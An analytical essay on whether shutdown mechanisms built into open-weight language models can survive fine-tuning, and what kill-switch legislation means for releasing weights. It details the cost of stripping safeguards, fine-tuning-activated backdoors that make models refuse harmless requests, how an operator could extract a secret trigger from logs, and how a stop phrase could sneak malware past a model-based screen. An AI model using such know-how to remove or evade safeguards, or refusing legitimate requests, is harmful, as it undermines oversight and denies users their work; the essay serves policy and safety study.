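Whether this reply succeeds depends on the size of the increase. Removing safeguards can cost very little if the model wasn't trained to resist tampering. *Self-Destructive Language Models* cites a 2023 case in which researchers removed GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten examples and less than $0.20, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Studies of protected models mostly report training steps rather than hours or dollars, so the costs below are estimates scaled from the earlier figures for *Deep Ignorance*, which were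 about 17 hours on two chips and $200 for 10,000 steps.

| Training | Steps | Time on two chips | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as TAR resisted consistently | 500 | 51 minutes | $10 |
| One full attack by Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 5.7 hours | $68 |
| A search of 40 attacks, 500 steps each | 20,000 | 34 hours | $400 |

The models are similar in size, but the amount of text per step differs, so these figures could be several times too high or too low. Even if they were ten times too low, the search would cost $4,000, far below what task blocking aims for.

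Training with TAR takes extra computing and makes the model less capable. Its 750 updates of 64 simulated steps come to 48,000 steps, or about $1,000 at the same rate, which any developer of a large model can afford. The lost ability is more serious because it affects every legitimate user, whereas an attacker pays for removal only once. If someone spent $20,000 on removal and 1,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $20 per person.

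Making a safeguard harder to remove therefore helps most against people who would damage it by accident or give up after one failed attempt. It may also delay a determined group, but by days at most on these figures. Tamper-resistant training does not make a shutdown's secret trigger harder to find.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

Simulated fine-tuning can also plant a behaviour that stays dormant until somebody fine-tunes the model. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen and colleagues did this with the loss

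L = λ_reg KL(θ, θ_r) + λ_ft L_target(ft(θ)) + λ_noise L_target(θ + ε)

The first term keeps the released model's output probabilities close to those of a normal model, θ_r. In the second term, ft(θ) is the model after 50 simulated steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, and L_target is low when that model shows the planted behaviour. The last term trains the model to show the same behaviour after random noise ε has shifted the weights. This noise stands in for kinds of fine-tuning that the simulation leaves out. The method uses the same shortcut as TAR.

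One planted behaviour resembles a shutdown because the fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests and gives a plausible excuse. The table shows refusal rates before and after 2,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | After general instructions | After programming | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, normal | 2.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, planted | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% |
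| Phi-2, normal | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Phi-2, planted | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning on mathematics data switched on the refusal behaviour, but fine-tuning on general instructions did not. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that examples of helpful answers directly counteract refusal, while mathematics data conflicts with it less.

The user's fine-tuning settings also mattered. A planted habit of advertising appeared in 44% of one model's answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 9% after LoRA and at most 5% at three other learning rates. Gloaguen and colleagues call the method robust, which is fair for an attack, since an attacker gains from every user whose settings happen to work. But these rates are far too low for a developer who needs a shutdown to work in nearly every copy. The researchers also tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

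### Could a shutdown use this and spare legitimate users?

If a model halted after any fine-tuning, a hospital that adapted it to medical notes could no longer use it, but someone who misused the downloaded model unchanged would never trigger the halt. The developer would have to make the halt depend on something besides fine-tuning.

A developer could train the shutdown mechanism to trigger only after harmful fine-tuning. The developer would simulate both harmful and ordinary fine-tuning, rewarding the model for halting after the harmful kind and for working normally after the ordinary kind. But harmful fine-tuning mostly consists of examples in which the model answers, and such examples kept the planted refusals from appearing. If harmful fine-tuning is rare, even a low error rate would also break many more legitimate models than the mechanism stops harmful ones. Suppose people make 10,000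 fine-tuned versions of a model, ten of them for harm. If the mechanism wrongly broke 1% of the others, it would destroy about 100 legitimate models to stop at most ten harmful ones.

Simulated fine-tuning seems more useful for preserving a halt that still requires a trigger phrase. The developer could minimise

L_halt(θ) + L_halt(ft(θ)) + L_use(θ) + L_use(ft(θ))

where L_halt is low when the model stops at the phrase, and L_use is low when it works normally on everything else, including phrases that merely resemble the trigger. This trains directly for all three tests of survival, before and after fine-tuning. Legitimate users could adapt the model freely and would never meet the halt unless the phrase appeared. Gloaguen and colleagues show that a related combination is possible, with a planted advertisement that appears only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contains a keyword.

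Such a halt might survive routine fine-tuning well, since PersistBD and P-Trojan, which had a similar aim, made triggers last longer. It would be harder to protect the halt from someone who knows about it and tries to remove it. The developer would have to simulate that attack by training on triggered prompts with normal answers, and TAR's small gains for refusals suggest that the protection would not last long.

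A dormant halt could also activate too early. The noise term trains the planted behaviour to appear when the weights shift at random, so Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that users quantize a model or add noise to it as an easy check for dormant behaviours. If a developer used that term to plant a halt that fine-tuning activates, a user who quantized the model just to make the file smaller might trigger it.

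## What the evidence means for releasing open weights

Several American politicians want AI companies to be able to shut down their models when ordered to. A shutdown mechanism built into the weights might look like a way to comply while still publishing them, so it matters whether the proposals cover downloaded copies.

### What lawmakers have asked for

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House in July 2026. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. After a serious incident, such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

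Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a duty on the developers of the most powerful systems, but the bill's definition is narrower. It covers only companies that operate the system, offer it to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This would almost certainly exclude a developer that only publishes weights for free, but it could include a large cloud company that downloaded the same weights and sold access to them. That company could comply by switching off its own servers.

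The bill is hardest to apply to a developer that hosts a model for paying customers and also publishes its weights. Read literally, it would require the developer to be able to shut down even the copies that other people run, which is impossible. A court would more likely apply the duty only to the hosted service, because the sponsors are worried about hosted models. In August, Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) told CNBC that the bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. But the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so a later rule could cover open-weight developers.

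The bill doesn't specify where the kill switch should be, so software on a company's own servers would satisfy it, although a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, describes the effort as forcing companies to embed one in their systems. A trigger in the weights would be a poor fit anyway, because a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish can't carry out the graduated measures the Secretary has to consider, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving essential services to a backup.

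California's plans are less settled, and none of them is law yet. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes recommendations, drawn up with four outside experts, that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

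If the requirement to demonstrate a shutdown covers downloaded copies, no open-weight developer could meet it, and it would in effect ban publishing the weights of large models. If it doesn't cover them, developers could avoid the requirement by publishing their weights. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to build a shutdown mechanism into the weights and present it as compliance.

California faced the same problem in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in the ETO AGORA collection of AI laws, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and the copies and derivatives that the developer controls, so it would not have required developers to be able to shut down a copy on somebody else's machine.

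Some switches don't depend on the developer. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from chips and data centres to networks and software. Whoever has technical control at a level can act there. The owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a network operator can block one address or many. These switches can stop a downloaded copy without touching its weights, so fine-tuning can't remove them. But the copy can be hard to find. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require a combination of broad switches, and broader switches disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident.

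### Recall works for hosted models only

The US government in effect used a kill switch on two hosted models in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Both models were then unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic didn't need a trigger planted in the weights, because customers could reach the models only through services it could cut off.

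The same order would have achieved very little against published weights. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published by Transformer, argues that an export control works only on something kept in one place. In the week of the ban, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 a few days later. The article calls these models comparable but concedes that they don't prove parity with Mythos. If the US or Chinese government had wanted to recover the downloaded copies a month later, it would have had to find each owner.

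Governments can still act before a release. Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the United States seemed certain to put trade restrictions on some Chinese technology companies, and that China was considering export limits that would include open-weight models. Such limits may prevent the next release, but they also give up its benefits. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights help researchers and businesses, particularly those with few resources, even though nobody can monitor how people use the copies. An embedded shutdown is attractive because it seems to keep those benefits while still allowing a kind of recall.

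### When an embedded shutdown would justify release

The argument is that a shutdown mechanism in the weights could make it acceptable to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, because somebody could halt a copy that is causing harm. This holds only if the mechanism survives in the harmful copies and the signal reaches them. The trigger must also stay secret after its first use, and unauthorized people must be unable to activate it.

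A well-made shutdown mechanism would probably survive in most copies, because many people never change the weights and a firmly trained trigger usually withstands 4-bit quantization. But the people who do the most harm are also the most likely to have removed it. Suppose people run 10,000 copies, of which 500 come from someone who stripped out the mechanism, and 90% of the rest still have it. Then about 86% of all copies can halt. If the stripped copies cause 80% of the harm, however, the copies that can halt cause only 18% of it. A developer could estimate the 86% from tests of routine use, but nobody can measure the 18% in advance, and it matters more for the decision to publish.

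An operator willing to stop a copy of the model can switch it off, so a shutdown signal matters only when the operator is unwilling, unknown or unaware of what the copy is doing. Someone else then has to get the signal into the model's input, which is hard. A chatbot on a private laptop receives only what its owner gives it, so outsiders may have no way to send it the signal.

An agent that breaks into computer systems is easier to reach because it reads its victims' files and web pages, where a company could plant the phrase as a trap. Suppose one target in five has done this and the phrase always works. An agent that chose targets at random would attack an average of four others before the phrase stopped it. If routine fine-tuning has cut the phrase's success rate to 20%, as it did in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent of Zhan and colleagues, the average rises to 24, assuming each encounter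 is independent. The agent's operator could also restart it after a shutdown.

The phrase that triggers such a trap is also hard to keep secret. The trap protects many companies only if they know the phrase, and a phrase that thousands of people know will leak. A developer who tells nobody still reveals the phrase by using it, because it stays in the input log of every copy that received it. An operator could probably find it in a log of 100,000 tokens with a few dozen test runs. That operator would then be an informed remover and could tell everyone else.

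The developer could plant a separate phrase for each emergency. But because all the phrases trigger the same response, training a model to ignore one could weaken the others. Huang and colleagues weakened unknown backdoors in a similar way, by planting a second one and then removing it through training.

Anyone who learns the phrase can also use it against other people. Someone could hide it in an email or a job application to stop an agent from processing it, which would usually be only a nuisance. The attack is more serious when the model is used for security. Suppose a business uses the model to screen incoming files for malware, and its software lets a file through if the check returns no clear verdict. An attacker who adds the phrase to a malicious file gets past the screen. If thousands of businesses use the same model this way, the same phrase works against all of them.

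Digital signatures would solve part of this problem, because only the developer could create a valid shutdown message. But anyone who saw a valid message could still send it to other copies. An expiry date in the message wouldn't prevent this, because a model has no clock and learns the date from whoever runs it. A serial number would prevent it, but only if the developer gave every downloader a different file. Signatures are the best protection against abuse, but they do little to make the mechanism harder to remove, because someone who found the signature check could cut it out.

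Some harm also happens before anyone can send a shutdown signal. A person who already has working instructions for making a toxin no longer needs the model. A shutdown triggered by the dangerous request itself, like the Self-Destruct trapdoor, could act in time without a signal or secret phrase. But it would have to survive attempts to remove it, and anyone trying to remove it would know which subject triggers it. Trained refusals have the same weakness, and fine-tuning has repeatedly removed them.

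### What embedding could still achieve

An embedded shutdown is easier to justify as an extra precaution on a model that would be acceptable to release without it. For example, a careless company might give an open-weight agent too much access and then lose track of where it is running. The company would want the mechanism to work and would not have tried to remove it. If the agent still reads a shared inbox or a task list, a stop phrase placed there could halt it.

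Embedding a shutdown mechanism might also give defenders time. The mechanism is in every unmodified copy from the day of release, whereas removing it takes some skill and, if the trigger is secret, a search for it. The advantage lasts until someone posts a copy with the mechanism removed. A delay of a few weeks helps most when defenders can act during it, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model is good at finding.

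Built-in shutdown mechanisms may suit stolen weights better than published ones. A developer who keeps a model private can add a mechanism without announcing it, so a thief doesn't know whether the file contains one, what triggers it or what it does. No legitimate outsider needs to fine-tune the file, so the developer can use designs that would be too disruptive in an open model. The developer would still have to get the shutdown signal to the thief's copy, unless the model stayed locked without a key.

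### False assurance and distrust

All these gains can disappear if the shutdown makes a developer less careful about what to publish. Suppose it prevents 30% of the harm a model would otherwise do. If the developer therefore decides to publish a model twice as dangerous, total harm rises by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). In their risk framework, Tse and colleagues already assume that users can strip labels built into open weights. A regulator should be at least as sceptical of a built-in shutdown, since people have more reason to remove it.

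A built-in shutdown mechanism also gives its developer lasting power over other people's systems. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This lack of clarity is worse for an embedded mechanism, which could halt a model at a hospital in another country, where staff have no contract with the developer and no obvious way to appeal. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, by contrast, a company that receives an order can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days.

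In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The dispute was about limits on military use and surveillance, not shutdowns in open weights, but the government's reasoning would seem to apply more strongly to a model that its developer had deliberately built to stop on command.

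Buyers in other countries would have similar doubts, and the developer has no easy way to reassure them. Publishing the design would let them check what the mechanism does, but it would also show people who want to remove it what to look for. If the developer kept the design secret and someone found the mechanism, the discovery would confirm the buyers' suspicions. Security-conscious operators would then have a legitimate reason to remove the mechanism, and anyone could use the versions they shared.

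### Other ways to limit the risk

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers have options between fully open and fully closed release. Several of these options address the same dangers as an embedded shutdown.

| Measure | What the developer can still reverse | What a determined remover needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded shutdown | Use of intact copies that the signal reaches | Examples of normal answers, or a filter for the trigger | False halts, sabotage and distrust |
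| Staged release | Everything until others have the weights | No more than for any open model, once published | Delay for legitimate users |
| Tampering tests before release | The decision to publish | An attack that the tests missed | Testing, and sometimes no release |
| Filtered training data | Nothing | Texts on the missing subject and training time | Weaker abilities in nearby subjects |
| Some weights kept in protected hardware | Access to the missing weights | A leak, or training to replace what is missing | Approved hardware and limits on fine-tuning |

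In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, then perhaps gives the weights to selected researchers, and publishes them only if nothing alarming happens. The developer can stop the release at any point until someone outside has a copy they could leak. However, hosted users use the model with its refusals and filters in place, so a year without alarming incidents is weak evidence about what people will do once they can remove those safeguards. Waiting also achieves less if a competitor publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

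Tampering tests address the missing evidence directly. Testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. Since at least one attack broke the refusals of every model in TamperBench, a developer should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. The release depends on a shutdown mechanism only if the model would be unacceptable, and the mechanism then has to meet all the conditions set out above, including surviving attacks by someone who knows about it. These tests cover only the attacks available at the time, but people can use better attacks on the published weights later.

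Filtering the training data protects a public copy of a model without any trigger or signal. In *Deep Ignorance*, the effect of filtering lasted far longer than that of safeguards added after training. Filtering works best for precise knowledge, such as laboratory methods, and is much less promising against the hacking agents that prompted the kill-switch proposals. Breaking into software draws on general programming skill, which a developer can't filter out of a model meant to write code.

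Keeping some of the weights in protected hardware, as AdaLoc does, comes closest to a real recall. A developer could design the hardware to need fresh permission every week, then stop a copy by withholding permission, without having to send a signal to an unwilling operator. But the public would no longer have a complete model, and the developer would have even more power over users than with a secret phrase. A single leak of the missing weights would also end the protection permanently, and the file would be small enough to share easily. Even without a leak, attackers might be able to train replacements.

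For a hacking agent whose weights are already public, the main remaining options are the switches outside the model that CSET describes. These are most useful when the agent runs on rented chips, because the data centre's operator knows who the customer is and can cut the power. But even a 70-billion-parameter model, stored in 4 bits, can run on a powerful workstation at home.
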